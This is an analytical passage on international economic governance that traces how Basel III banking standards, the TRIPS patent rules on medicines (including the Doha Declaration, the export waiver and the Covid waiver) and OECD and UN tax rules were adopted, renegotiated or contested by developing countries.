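The financial crisis of 2008 weakened the case for Basel II in the countries that had written it. Basel III raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable form of capital, to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a "conservation buffer" of 2.5%. A bank that lets its capital fall into the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses. A bank with $1 billion of risk-weighted assets, for example, needs $70 million of common equity to avoid those limits. The 1988 accord would have required it to hold $40 million of core capital, which the accord defined more loosely.

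Basel III also introduced a leverage ratio of at least 3% and two liquidity rules. One requires enough easily sold assets to survive a 30-day run on the bank, and the other requires stable funding for long-term loans. From 2017, Basel III also limited the use of internal models by requiring that a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets be at least 72.5% of the amount calculated under the standardised rules. This limit partly addresses the complaint that models favoured large banks. But regulators and economists in rich countries had reached the same view after their own banks failed, so the limit is weak evidence that the rule-takers' objections had persuaded anyone.

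The 2009 enlargement had brought the large emerging economies into the Committee by the time it was negotiating Basel III, but nearly all poorer countries stayed outside. South Africa is the only African member, and Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Vietnam have no seat. Jones finds that developed countries dominate even the standing group that consults non-members.

It is harder to establish whether the new members changed the rules. The BIS official who criticised zero weights also said that the enlargement had "materially contributed" to Basel III, but he was speaking for an institution with an interest in the Committee's reputation. The University of Oxford's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption* calls the influence of the Committee's developing-country members "unclear". Jones reports that regulators from emerging economies were less engaged in the Committee's work.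 They had fewer specialists, while officials from the older members had long experience of the process and continued to lead the debate.

The content of Basel III also suggests that their influence was limited. *Six Recommendations for Making Basel III Work for Emerging Markets* (Rojas-Suarez and Beck 2019) describes it as calibrated mainly for advanced economies. Many developing countries are more exposed to swings in commodity prices and to foreign-currency borrowing, and Rojas-Suarez and Beck think these risks may require cruder tools, such as direct limits on lending. Trade finance may be an exception. Jones and colleagues mention earlier changes to its treatment that took emerging markets into account, although they expect the limit on internal models to raise its cost again.

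New members may have had influence that outsiders cannot see, because the Committee decides by consensus and its records for these years are closed. A member can keep a proposal out of the text without leaving any public trace. On the available evidence, the enlargement increased the Committee's legitimacy more than it changed the content of its rules. New members had some room to adapt the rules, despite the reviews that came with membership. Indonesia wrote a much simpler rule on securitisation, the bundling of loans into tradable bonds, and reviewers still judged it "largely compliant" because the country's market was so small.

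### Kenya and Ethiopia

Countries outside the Committee had more freedom, and they used it in different ways. A University of Oxford research project studied 11 developing countries and regions, drawing on documents and on interviews with more than 200 regulators, bankers and experts between September 2016 and February 2018 (*Developing countries navigating global banking standards*). Regulators in neighbouring Kenya and Ethiopia, for example, reached almost opposite decisions.

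In Kenya, politicians, large banks and the central bank all favoured adopting international standards. Politicians wanted to attract foreign capital, large banks wanted to expand in the region, and the central bank wanted better tools to supervise an increasingly complex banking sector. But the central bank adopted only parts of the standards. It took the standardised part of Basel II and left out internal models. From Basel III it took the new definition of capital and the conservation buffer, but it kept its own simpler liquidity rules, which Jones and colleagues think may suit Kenyan banks better.

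In January 2019 Ethiopia was the only one of the 11 cases without any component of Basel II or III. Donors and the IMF had exposed staff at the National Bank of Ethiopia to both standards, but the bank declined to adopt them and concentrated on Basel I. Ethiopian banks did fairly simple business and had little contact with the outside world, so they had few foreign investors or supervisors to reassure. The government also wanted to direct credit to industry, as South Korea and other East Asian economies had done, and Basel II and III fit poorly with that policy because they assume that markets allocate most credit.

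The contrast supports Simmons's view that market pressure spreads financial rules. Iran's announcement, three days after sanctions were lifted in January 2016, that it would move quickly to adopt the latest Basel standards also supports it. The West African Economic and Monetary Union, a group of eight mostly French-speaking countries, is harder to explain by market pressure. Its banks did little business abroad and showed little enthusiasm, but its regulators, encouraged by the IMF and supervisors elsewhere, planned an ambitious adoption of Basel II and III. By January 2019 they had adopted at least ten components. The regulators' professional standing seems to have mattered more there than the banks' access to markets.

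Direct pressure was weaker than many people had assumed. The University of Oxford's *Key findings* concludes that local politicians, regulators and banks shaped most decisions, and that global banks, the IMF and the World Bank usually mattered less. Jones had expected foreign banks to lobby for Basel standards to gain an edge over local rivals, but found that they generally adapted to local conditions. She also argues that regulators under strong pressure both to adopt and to refuse are likely to choose mock compliance. The project measured rules on paper more reliably than enforcement, so Kenya's adoption may be shallower than its rulebook suggests.

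### The outcome, and why no rival body arose

The Basel standards as a whole survived through selective adoption. Almost every country has a version of the 1988 capital ratio in force, but many countries outside the Committee have left out internal models and the more complex parts of Basel III. No other group of states has issued a competing capital standard. The OECD test did not survive, and its removal in 2004 looks like renegotiation, since states had complained about it. If it was, it counts against the claim that founders concede nothing to challengers with no alternative, but only weakly, because the founders had their own reasons to remove the test and took more than a decade to do so.

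Countries were free to choose which Basel rules to adopt, which is probably the main reason no rival body arose. Ethiopia broke no promise by refusing Basel II, and it did not need another institution to do so. A rival would have added little to that freedom, and it would have required money and scarce expert staff.

The Basel rules were attractive to countries like Kenya because foreign investors and supervisors already knew what they meant. A rival standard would also have lacked that recognition, so it would have imposed costs without bringing the same access, even if it suited local banks better.

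The complainants also had different interests. Hong Kong and Singapore, both rich financial centres, wanted better treatment under the existing system, while poorer states had more to fear from ratings. This fits Simmons's prediction that opponents would struggle to act together. After 2009, the states best able to organise and pay for a rival standard also had seats on the Committee. China, the United States and Japan, all members, were home to 37 of the world's 100 largest banks in 2017. A capital standard without any of them would have covered little of international banking.

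Excluded states may still have been dissatisfied. Rojas-Suarez and Beck propose that the IMF, the World Bank and the Basel Committee treat compliance with the Core Principles, instead of Basel III, as the main sign of good regulation in developing countries. That would reduce the pressure to adopt unsuitable rules, but the Basel Committee would still write the standard by which investors judge these countries.

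## Medicines and patents: how TRIPS was reinterpreted but not replaced

TRIPS left governments much less choice than the Basel rules did, because a WTO member that must grant patents on medicines but refuses can face trade sanctions. Before TRIPS, each country decided for itself whether to grant them. Carlos Correa, who headed the commission that instructed Argentina's negotiators, recalls in South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025) that more than 50 countries granted no patents on medicines when the talks began. Italy had begun to grant them only in 1978.

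### How an industry draft became a global rule

American drug, software, entertainment and semiconductor companies campaigned in the 1980s for international rules against copying. Pfizer and IBM led at least one of their coalitions. The companies argued that weak patent law was a barrier to trade because cheap copies filled foreign markets before American products could arrive. The US government accepted this argument and assigned a trade official, Harvey Bale, to win over the European Communities and Japan. Bale later headed the drug industry's international federation.

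In 1988 industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan drafted a legal text. In *WTO TRIPS Agreement* (2025), her account of negotiating for India, Watal describes the text as very close to the final agreement. Correa doubts that TRIPS would exist without the drug companies. He now runs the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, and may be inclined to stress the industry's part. But Edmund Pratt, Pfizer's chief executive at the time, also credited his company with "a leadership role".

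Trade negotiations offered a means of enforcement that the older patent treaties lacked. Abbott (2025) explains in *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World* that the industries expected developing countries to be more careful about breaking patent rules if the penalty could fall on their farm and commodity exports.

Developing countries resisted a full agreement until 1989. Brazil's ambassador, Rubens Ricupero, argued that its sponsors wanted to freeze rich countries' technological lead, at a time when developing countries did about 6% of the world's research and development. Pressure on exports weakened this resistance. At the Montreal review meeting in 1988, rich countries made clear that they would offer nothing on farm goods or textiles without a deal on intellectual property. The United States also used Section 301 of its trade law, which allows it to retaliate against foreign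 practices it considers unfair. It imposed sanctions on Brazil, which did not grant patents on medicines, and put India on a watch list in 1989. Some governments hoped that a multilateral agreement would end these measures, but the United States has listed India every year since.

An informal group of about ten rich and ten developing countries did the detailed bargaining and kept no records. The developing countries in the group came from Asia and Latin America. African governments had small delegations and other priorities. Correa recalls junior diplomats facing the head of the US Copyright Office on subjects they barely knew. The legal scholar Peter Drahos holds that fair bargaining between states requires representation of all interests, full information and no coercion. In *Doha Twenty Years On*, Vawda and Shozi (2022) conclude that the TRIPS talks met none of these conditions.

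Watal's account suggests that this is slightly too harsh, because India won a point that later became very important. India wanted to keep its compulsory licences, by which a government permits someone to make a patented product without the owner's consent, but the United States proposed to allow them only on very restrictive grounds. Watal first tried to build an alliance of Commonwealth countries with similar laws, but it collapsed under American pressure. India then proposed merging the draft article on compulsory licences with the one on governments' own use of patents, so that the same conditions would apply to both. The European Communities, Canada and Japan supported the idea, which left the United States isolated. The resulting Article 31 sets conditions for how a government issues a compulsory licence but does not limit the reasons for issuing one.

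### What TRIPS required for medicines

TRIPS requires WTO members to grant twenty-year patents in all fields of technology, including medicines. Members must also prevent unfair commercial use of the test data that companies submit to drug regulators. Developing countries, New Zealand and others blocked a stronger rule that would have given companies exclusive rights over those data.

Rich countries had one year to comply with TRIPS, and developing countries had until 2000. Developing countries that had not previously patented medicines could wait until 2005. The least developed countries had until 2006, and WTO members have since extended those countries' deadline for medicines to 2033. India waited until 2005, then took advantage of the lack of a definition of "invention" in TRIPS. Its law refuses patents on minor changes to known drugs unless the changes make the drug significantly more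 effective.

Under Article 31, an applicant for a compulsory licence must normally seek a voluntary licence first, although the government can waive this step in an emergency. The patent owner must receive adequate payment and be able to seek judicial or similar review. The licence cannot be exclusive, and production must be "predominantly" for the domestic market.

The limit on exports mattered most to the poorest countries. If India licensed a local firm to make 10 million tablets of a patented drug, the firm could sell 7 million at home and export 3 million, but it could not make all 10 million for Rwanda. Matthews (2004), in *The WTO Decision on Implementation of Paragraph 6 of the Doha Declaration*, estimates that only about a dozen developing countries could make generic drugs in significant quantities. The others could import unpatented copies from India, but would lose that source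 for new drugs once India began granting patents in 2005.

### From the South African lawsuit to the Doha Declaration

In 1997 South Africa passed a law that allowed its health minister to override drug patents and to permit parallel imports, meaning purchases of a patented drug from a country where the patent owner sells it for less. About 40 drug companies sued (Matthews counts 41, while Syam, Munoz and colleagues (2021) count 39 in *The Doha Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health*). The case reached court in March 2001, at the height of the AIDS epidemic, and the companies dropped it after an international campaign. Their legal argument had some merit, since the law lacked some of the detailed safeguards that Article 31 requires, so bad publicity probably did more than legal weakness to end the case.

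The United States had meanwhile brought a WTO complaint against Brazil, whose law allowed compulsory licences when a patent owner did not manufacture in the country. The two governments settled in mid-2001. Brazil kept its law but agreed to consult the United States before using it against an American patent owner.

African governments took the issue to the WTO's TRIPS Council, which held a special session in June 2001. In September they and other developing countries submitted a draft declaration. The United States was in a weak position to object because, after the anthrax attacks that autumn, its own health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic to get a lower price. Rich countries also needed developing countries' consent to launch a new trade round at the ministerial meeting in Doha that November, after failing to launch one in Seattle in 1999.

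The table compares the main demands, as Syam and colleagues list them, with what ministers agreed in the WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001).

| Demand in 2001 | Result at Doha |
|---|---|
| Nothing in TRIPS shall prevent measures to protect public health | Ministers agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" such measures |
| Freedom to allow parallel imports | Accepted |
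| Compulsory licences without prior negotiation in emergencies | Accepted, with each government free to decide what counts as an emergency and on what grounds it grants licences |
| Production for export to countries that cannot make their own medicines | Postponed, with instructions to find an "expeditious solution" by the end of 2002 |
| More time for developing and least developed countries | Granted only to the least developed, for medicines |
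| Restraint in using sanctions and WTO complaints against health measures | Left out |

The United States had wanted to limit the Declaration to AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, but it gave way, and the text covers any disease. American drug companies strongly opposed the result.

The Declaration did not change the text of TRIPS, and Watal describes it roughly as only confirming rights that governments already had. But drug companies and the United States had been disputing those rights in court and at the WTO, and the Declaration made such claims much harder to sustain. In a later case about plain packaging for tobacco, a WTO panel treated it as a "subsequent agreement" on how to interpret TRIPS. No government has since brought a WTO complaint over another's compulsory licence for a medicine.

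### How the export system works

Negotiators missed the 2002 deadline. The European Community suggested either a new exception to Article 31's limit on exports or a broader reading of Article 30, which allows limited exceptions to patent rights. The World Health Organization preferred the Article 30 route because it would put no extra procedural burden on countries without factories. The United States pushed for a temporary waiver with many conditions. The decision of 30 August 2003 was a waiver, and most of the conditions were about preventing cheap drugs from leaking into rich markets. It works as follows:

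1. The importing country notifies the WTO of the medicine and the quantity it needs. Unless it is a least developed country, it must also establish that it cannot make enough itself.
2. If the medicine is under patent there, the importing country issues its own compulsory licence or states that it intends to.
3. A manufacturer abroad seeks a voluntary licence from the patent owner and, if that fails, applies to its own government for a compulsory one.
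4. The exporting government licenses only the amount requested, requires the firm to export all of it, and notifies the WTO of the terms.
5. The firm gives the product distinctive labels or packaging and publishes the quantities online before shipping.
6. The patent owner receives payment in the exporting country, and the importing country takes reasonable steps to stop anyone re-exporting the medicine.

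A country that later needs more of the medicine has to start again with a new notification.

Rwanda is the only country to have received medicines in this way. In July 2007 it notified the WTO that it wanted 260,000 packs of a three-drug HIV tablet made by Apotex, a Canadian generics company. Canada, which had passed a law in 2004 to implement the system, issued the licence in September 2007 for 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year. Apotex then had to win Rwanda's public tender. It delivered the first batch in September 2008 and the rest a year later. The company said it would not use the process again unless Canada simplified it.

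Defenders of the system can point out that Rwanda's own notification was short and that Canadian law and the tender caused much of the delay. They can also argue that few countries needed the system while Indian firms could still copy most older drugs, though this argument has weakened as more drugs have come under patent in India. During the Covid pandemic, Bolivia notified the WTO that it wanted 15 million vaccine doses from another Canadian firm, Biolyse, but Canada never issued the licence. The system can deliver medicines, but it depends on a willing manufacturer and a willing government in another country, and neither has much to gain from a small order.

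WTO members agreed in December 2005 to make the waiver permanent as Article 31bis, which took effect in January 2017 after two-thirds of them had accepted it. According to South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 25 members had still not accepted it, and the system remains "practically unused". In 2023, the amended agreement applied in Côte d'Ivoire and the original one in neighbouring Ghana, according to Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023). The practical difference is small, because the 2003 waiver still covers members that have not accepted the amendment.

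### The Covid waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending the TRIPS rules on patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets for products used to prevent, treat or contain Covid. They argued that licensing one patent at a time would be too slow when a single vaccine could involve many patents in many countries. The EU, Switzerland and the drug industry replied that supply was limited by shortages of factories, raw materials and know-how. A waiver would not have forced companies to teach anyone how to make an mRNA vaccine, so the opponents had a point about the first year or two. The case for a waiver was stronger for pills, which generic firms can copy more easily than vaccines.

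The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, but the EU continued to resist. The decision ministers adopted in June 2022 waived only Article 31's limit on exports, as Correa and Syam note. For five years, eligible developing countries can export any share of the Covid vaccines they make under a compulsory licence. By the time the decision was adopted, many countries had more vaccine than they could use.

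Ministers gave themselves six months to decide whether to extend the waiver to tests and treatments. They missed that deadline, and the ministerial conference of early 2024 ended without an extension. The TRIPS Council discussed the 2022 decision in November 2026. Some members called the decision late and limited in scope, and one said bureaucratic burdens had kept its use low, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026). Others said companies would not invest in new treatments without strong patents.

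### The 2026 ministerial conference

At their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, ministers let lapse a promise not to bring "non-violation" complaints under TRIPS, an older protection for developing countries. WTO rules allow a government to bring such a complaint against a measure that breaks no rule but deprives it of a benefit it could reasonably have expected. If a country capped the price of a patented drug, for example, an ordinary complaint would fail because TRIPS does not regulate prices. In a non-violation complaint, the patent owner's government could argue that the cap takes away the value it expected from the patent, and could ask for compensation or some other adjustment. TRIPS barred these complaints for its first five years, and from 2001 ministers repeatedly renewed the promise not to bring them.

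Most members, including the EU, Japan and Canada, wanted to continue the TRIPS ban. Only the United States and Switzerland had expressed reservations. Its renewal became tied to a separate ban on customs duties for digital transmissions, which the United States wanted to make permanent and which Brazil and Turkey opposed. Both bans lapsed. Third World Network quotes unnamed participants as saying that the United States refused to renew the TRIPS ban. Turkey dropped its opposition to a temporary extension of the digital ban in May, but Brazil did not, and the WTO's General Council again failed to agree, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026).

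Lawyers disagree about whether governments can now file non-violation complaints. In South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026), Viviana Munoz Tellez and Nirmalya Syam argue that these complaints remain unavailable until ministers agree by consensus on their scope. Gervais (2026), in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, thinks governments can file them but would find it very hard to win. He notes that the United States and Switzerland accept that such complaints cannot target measures covered by a TRIPS exception, which should protect most compulsory licences. IELP Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) also suggests that a surge in cases is unlikely. The greater risk is probably that rich countries will threaten complaints in bilateral talks, where a small government might give way to avoid the expense.

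The lapse also shows that a concession is easier for one member to end if it needs regular renewal. The United States could end the ban on non-violation complaints by withholding its consent to renew it, but would need every other member's consent to repeal the Doha Declaration, which has no expiry date.

### Did bilateral deals undo the Doha Declaration?

Vawda and Shozi argue that rich countries deliberately undermined the Declaration after 2001. Their main evidence is the "TRIPS-plus" terms in trade agreements, terms that go beyond what TRIPS requires. These include patents longer than twenty years, a ban on approving a generic drug while a patent is in force, and limits on the grounds for compulsory licences, which the Declaration leaves to each government. The US–Singapore agreement of 2003, for example, limits those grounds.

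Another common term gives drug companies exclusive rights over their test data, the rule that developing countries had kept out of TRIPS. Suppose a regulator approves a new drug in 2026 and a trade deal protects the data for five years. The government could issue a compulsory licence in 2027, but unless the deal made an exception, the generic manufacturer would have to repeat the original trials or wait until 2031 to rely on them. The country would still have the right that ministers confirmed at Doha, but could make little use of it.

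Such terms can also benefit rich countries that did not negotiate them. TRIPS has no general exception for new trade agreements, so a country that gives American companies stronger patent rights must normally give the same rights to companies from every other WTO member.

This supports Drezner's claim that the United States took back in bilateral deals what it had conceded at the WTO, but it may not have taken back everything. Bilateral terms bind only the governments that accept them, while the Declaration applies to all WTO members. The United States softened its demands in 2007, when Congress secured more flexible terms on medicines in the agreements with Peru, Colombia and Panama. After the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, the remaining eleven countries suspended the provisions on test data and longer patent terms. They had apparently accepted those provisions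 to gain access to the American market, and saw little reason to keep them without it.

Recent deals are mixed evidence. In the October 2025 agreement between the United States and Malaysia, the specific intellectual property obligations that Abbott reports concern enforcement against copyright and trademark infringement. Vawda and Shozi list agreements between African countries and the EU or Britain, but these mainly illustrate new rules on settling disputes. Neither example offers much evidence about medicines. National law also partly explains why governments make little use of their rights. In a November 2025 report with Boston University, the South Centre found significant unused room in the compulsory licensing laws of 15 middle-income countries.

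The challengers therefore won a lasting change in what WTO law permits, but the founders reduced its practical value in countries that signed stricter deals or feared American retaliation. The effect is hard to measure because a government that decides against issuing a licence out of fear leaves no record of the decision.

### The outcome for each part of TRIPS

| Part of the agreement | Outcome | Main reason for the judgement |
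|---|---|---|
| Twenty-year patents on medicines | Survived largely intact | The text is unchanged, and India and other former opponents have put it into law |
| Compulsory licences for the home market | Renegotiated | The 2001 Declaration granted several written demands |
| Licences for export | Renegotiated, with little practical effect | Members amended the text, but only Rwanda has received medicines under it |
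| Deadlines for the least developed countries | Renegotiated | Members have extended them repeatedly |
| Covid products | Renegotiated narrowly | Ministers granted a temporary waiver for vaccines but not for tests or treatments |
| Non-violation complaints | Unresolved | The ban lapsed in 2026, and members disagree about what follows |
| Copyright, trademarks and designs | Survived, apart from the extra time for the least developed countries | Challengers concentrated on medicines and won no comparable change to the rules |

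No part of TRIPS has split into competing sets of rules. The closest thing to a rival text is a treaty that members of the UN's intellectual property agency adopted in 2024, which will require patent applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources they use. Developing countries had sought such a rule in the TRIPS Council for years. The treaty is better described as an addition to TRIPS than as a rival, because it is not yet in force and a country could comply with both.

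Developing countries had little reason to build a full replacement for TRIPS. Leaving it would have meant leaving the WTO, and the concession they wanted most was a favorable interpretation of the existing text. They got it without a rival forum, which is some evidence against the view that founders concede only to challengers that have an alternative forum. But they had leverage, because rich countries could not start a new trade round without their agreement.

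Abbott expects TRIPS standards to persist even if the WTO fades, because governments have written them into national laws and other trade agreements. He compares them to a "common law" of intellectual property. The Doha Declaration may be less secure in that case. It is a decision of WTO ministers about a WTO agreement, so a trade deal that copies TRIPS patent rules preserves the Doha interpretation only if negotiators include it too.

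## Tax: from the OECD's blacklist to a rival convention at the United Nations

A government that rejects TRIPS has to leave the WTO, but one that rejects the OECD's tax rules doesn't have to give up a comparable membership. It risks sanctions from the founders or losing tax revenue to another country. Outsiders have challenged these rules in three rounds since 1998. They first fought a blacklist of tax havens, then the terms of the profit-shifting project, and since 2022 they have disputed the OECD's right to lead.

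### The blacklist of 2000

In April 1998 the OECD published *Harmful Tax Competition*, a report on places that attracted foreign money with low taxes and secrecy. Its first criterion for a tax haven was no tax, or almost none, on the income in question. The others were withholding information from other tax authorities, keeping rules opaque, and letting companies register there without doing any real business.

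In a June 2000 report, the OECD named 35 tax havens, many of them small islands. Six others, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, stayed off the list by promising in advance to change their rules. The 35 had until July 2001 to make similar promises or face coordinated sanctions, such as the loss of tax deductions for payments to companies there. The report also listed 47 potentially harmful tax regimes in OECD member countries, but members had until April 2003 to remove them and faced no blacklist.

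The listed governments made this difference their main argument. Switzerland and Luxembourg, which both had strict bank secrecy, had abstained on the 1998 report. The United States did not tax most bank interest paid to foreigners and rarely reported it to their home governments, and Delaware registered companies without asking who owned them. Barbados and other small states, working through the Commonwealth, called for a "level playing field", meaning that they would accept common rules only if OECD members did too. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Havens in a Storm* (2006) that the argument hurt the OECD because its influence depends on its reputation for impartial expertise.

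The small states also found allies in Washington. Campaigners for low taxes lobbied the new Bush administration, and members of the Congressional Black Caucus objected to the OECD project's effect on Caribbean economies. On 10 May 2001 the Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, said he was "troubled by the underlying premise that low tax rates are somehow suspect". He still wanted foreign governments to hand over information that would help the United States catch its own tax evaders. The OECD revised the project accordingly in November 2001.

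| Part of the project | In 2000 | After November 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Low taxes for companies with no real local business | Havens had to end them | Dropped as a condition for leaving the list |
| Exchange of information | Required | Kept |
| Transparent rules and ownership records | Required | Kept |
| Sanctions on havens | Possible from July 2001, before members' own deadline | Not to start before those on OECD members with harmful regimes |

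This meets the test for renegotiation because the challengers had asked for equal treatment and the OECD changed the terms. It is harder to say how much of the change they caused. The level-playing-field argument had slowed the project before O'Neill spoke, but the attack on low taxes ended only when the United States, the OECD's largest member, stopped supporting it. That fits Drezner's view of great-power agreement better than the theory that challengers need a rival body. The Commonwealth gave small states a place to meet the OECD, but it could not have issued competing tax rules.

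By April 2002 only seven jurisdictions were left on the list of uncooperative havens. Most of the others had promised to exchange information, some on the express condition that OECD members did the same. Because Switzerland and Luxembourg kept their bank secrecy, few agreements followed.

### How information exchange came back

In 2008 leaked records from a Liechtenstein bank and an American investigation of the Swiss bank UBS revealed widespread tax evasion, just as governments needed money for bank rescues. The G20 threatened sanctions, and in the weeks before its London summit in April 2009, Switzerland, Luxembourg, Austria and Belgium dropped their objections to the OECD's standard on exchanging information, and Hong Kong, Singapore and Liechtenstein promised to adopt it.

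At first the standard required tax authorities to exchange information only on request. The authority asking had to identify a taxpayer and explain why the information was "foreseeably relevant" to its own taxes. A jurisdiction left the OECD's new "grey list" once it had signed twelve exchange agreements, and it could easily do that without exposing many clients. Some havens signed with one another, and a package of agreements with the Nordic countries, Greenland and the Faroe Islands counted as seven of the twelve.

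Later in 2009 the OECD reorganised its forum on transparency so that countries outside the OECD could join on equal terms and all the forum's members would undergo reviews. The United States went further on its own with a 2010 law that required foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. The banks needed access to American markets, so their governments signed agreements to let them comply. Once banks had built systems to report Americans' accounts, it cost less to extend them to other countries' taxpayers. The OECD issued a common standard for the automatic exchange of account information in 2014, and exchanges began in 2017. Under the standard, a bank works out where each customer is resident for tax and reports the account's balance and income to its own tax authority, which sends the information to the customer's country of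 residence every year.

The second attempt required less of havens than the first, because they could keep their zero tax rates. The United States also supported it, and the OECD's own secrecy jurisdictions had given in, so small states could no longer use the excuse they had relied on since 2001. Equal membership may have helped to keep small states in, but it came after the promises of early 2009 and so cannot explain why they were made. The arrangement was also not completely fair, because the United States never joined the 2014 standard and sends many partners less information than it receives from them.

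Most of the world's governments now belong to the forum, though Brazil's delegate to the UN talks estimated in August 2026 that about 60 UN member states had still not joined. Poor countries that belong often get little from automatic exchange, because they must first show that they can collect and protect the same kind of data themselves.

### Joining a finished project on an equal footing

The OECD opened the Inclusive Framework in 2016, a year after it finished the 15 Actions against profit shifting. New members had to accept the whole package, pay a fee, undergo reviews and carry out four minimum standards. These standards dealt with harmful tax regimes, the abuse of tax treaties, reports by large multinationals on their profits in each country, and the settlement of disputes between tax authorities. In return, new members could speak and object in the bodies that monitored the package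 and wrote any further rules.

This "equal footing" gave a new member no right to reopen the four standards, and it did nothing about differences in staff. The Framework decides by consensus, which in practice means no member objects, so a finance ministry with two treaty specialists could unintentionally agree to a long technical paper by failing to answer in time.

Staying out also carried a risk, because the European Union began its own blacklist in 2017 and made commitment to the four minimum standards one of the tests. A Caribbean territory with no corporate tax had little to gain from rules against profit shifting but good reason to avoid that list. This resembles Gruber's account of states that join because the founders have made staying outside worse.

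### The two pillars, and the four members that stood aside

In October 2021, 136 of the Framework's 140 members agreed to the two-pillar deal. Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business or a dependent agent there. The first pillar would let countries where a very large company had customers tax a share of its profits even if it had neither. It covered groups with worldwide revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%, and reallocated a quarter of the profit above that margin. In exchange, governments would give up their taxes on digital services. The second pillar, the 15% minimum tax, covers groups with revenue of at least €750 million.

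The effect of the first pillar on a country like Kenya is easiest to see with an invented company, which has €30 billion in revenue and €6 billion in profit and makes 2% of its sales in Kenya:

- Profit above the 10% margin: €6 billion − €3 billion = €3 billion
- Share for market countries: 25% × €3 billion = €750 million
- Kenya's part: 2% × €750 million = €15 million of taxable profit
- Tax at Kenya's 30% rate: €4.5 million

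In 2021 Kenya had a 1.5% tax on revenue from digital services. That tax would raise €9 million from the company's €600 million of Kenyan sales if all of them were digital. The first pillar would raise more than that tax only from companies with margins above 30%, and would raise nothing from a company with revenue of €15 billion.

Kenya did not want to give up its digital tax on these terms. Nigeria's tax authority said few companies operating there would meet the thresholds, and it objected to sending disputes to binding arbitration abroad. Pakistan had accepted an outline in July 2021 but did not join the final statement, and Sri Lanka joined neither. Both said less in public about their reasons. Sri Lanka used tax holidays to attract investors, and a minimum tax makes those less valuable.

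The deal did contain concessions to poorer members. A small economy would gain a taxing right once a company had €250,000 of sales there, against €1 million elsewhere. Some developing countries could choose whether to accept binding arbitration on certain issues. The first pillar was itself a concession, because it accepted the principle, which India and other developing countries had pressed for, that a country may tax a company with no physical presence there. But the pillar needed a new treaty, and negotiators missed their June 2024 deadline for signing one.

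Even some members that had refused the deal adopted the minimum tax. Kenya put a 15% minimum into law in December 2024, and Nigeria did so in 2025. Other countries could collect whatever minimum tax a member did not, so refusing it had little value as a protest.

### The vote to negotiate at the United Nations

Nigeria brought the issue to the General Assembly in late 2022 on behalf of the African Group of 54 states. In December the Assembly agreed to begin discussions, with a tax convention as one possibility. A year later Nigeria proposed a committee to prepare a convention. VATupdate, a trade digest, reports that a British amendment to the proposal failed by 107 votes to 55. The table combines the later vote counts from Bloomberg Law's *UN General Assembly Passes Resolution for Tax Framework Treaty* (2023), Tax Journal's *UN tax framework convention terms of reference adopted* and EY (2025).

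| Date | Body and decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Assembly's economic committee, to prepare a convention | 125 | 48 | 9 |
| December 2023 | General Assembly, same resolution | 111 | 46 | 10 |
| August 2024 | Drafting committee, terms of reference | 110 | 8 | 44 |
| December 2024 | General Assembly, to adopt the terms and open negotiations | 119 | 9 | 43 |

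Most of the opposition changed form between 2023 and 2024 rather than disappearing, although far fewer states voted against the process. EU members moved from voting against it to abstaining. Before the final vote in December 2024, 49 states voted against one paragraph of the resolution and 48 against another. Nine states still opposed the whole text: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

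The terms of reference provided for a framework convention and two protocols, which are separate treaties that a party to the convention may choose to join. One protocol covers income from cross-border services, and governments chose tax disputes as the subject of the other at their organisational session in February 2025. The United States walked out on the first day of that session and invited others to follow, but none did. The United Nations (2026) counted 137 countries at the fourth session a year later.

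### What the drafts would change

Article 5 of the draft convention, on the fair allocation of taxing rights, is the part that matters most to the African Group. The United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), dated January, gave a right to tax part of a company's income to every country where the company creates value, has a market, generates revenue or carries on economic activity. The July draft was weaker, saying that a fair allocation would "reflect the real economic contribution" of each country and that parties would "explore and pursue" ways to achieve one. It also removed from the article a duty to renegotiate inconsistent treaties.

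Much of the argument in August was over the word "and", which the new draft used to join four links between a company and a country (value creation, a market, revenue, and users or data). India read this as requiring all the links at once and asked for "or". Singapore, Norway, China and others had the opposite worry, that several countries could each claim the same income. Tax Justice Network Africa's *Updates from the Fifth Session of the historic Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee (INC)* (2026) records that the African Group also wanted "or", along with the return of "economic activity" and binding duties to change laws and treaties.

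Article 21 kept a weaker version of the duty to renegotiate. Existing treaties would stay in force, but parties would take "progressive and meaningful steps" to align them with the convention. If one party asked to renegotiate a treaty, the other would have to negotiate in good faith.

The services protocol would let a country tax fees that its residents pay to foreign providers, including those of automated digital services, even if the provider has no local office. The main dispute is whether to tax the whole payment (gross taxation) or only the profit (net taxation). Suppose a foreign company receives $100 million in fees from a country and has $95 million in costs. A 10% tax on the gross payment takes $10 million, twice the profit. A 30% tax on the profit takes $1.5 million. But if the company pays a related company in a tax haven another $4 million for the use of a brand, its reported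 profit falls to $1 million and the tax to $300,000. European states, Japan and the United Arab Emirates stress the danger that a gross tax will exceed the profit. The African Group answers that tax authorities with few auditors cannot police profit shifting between related companies, and that a customer or bank can withhold a gross tax at the time of payment.

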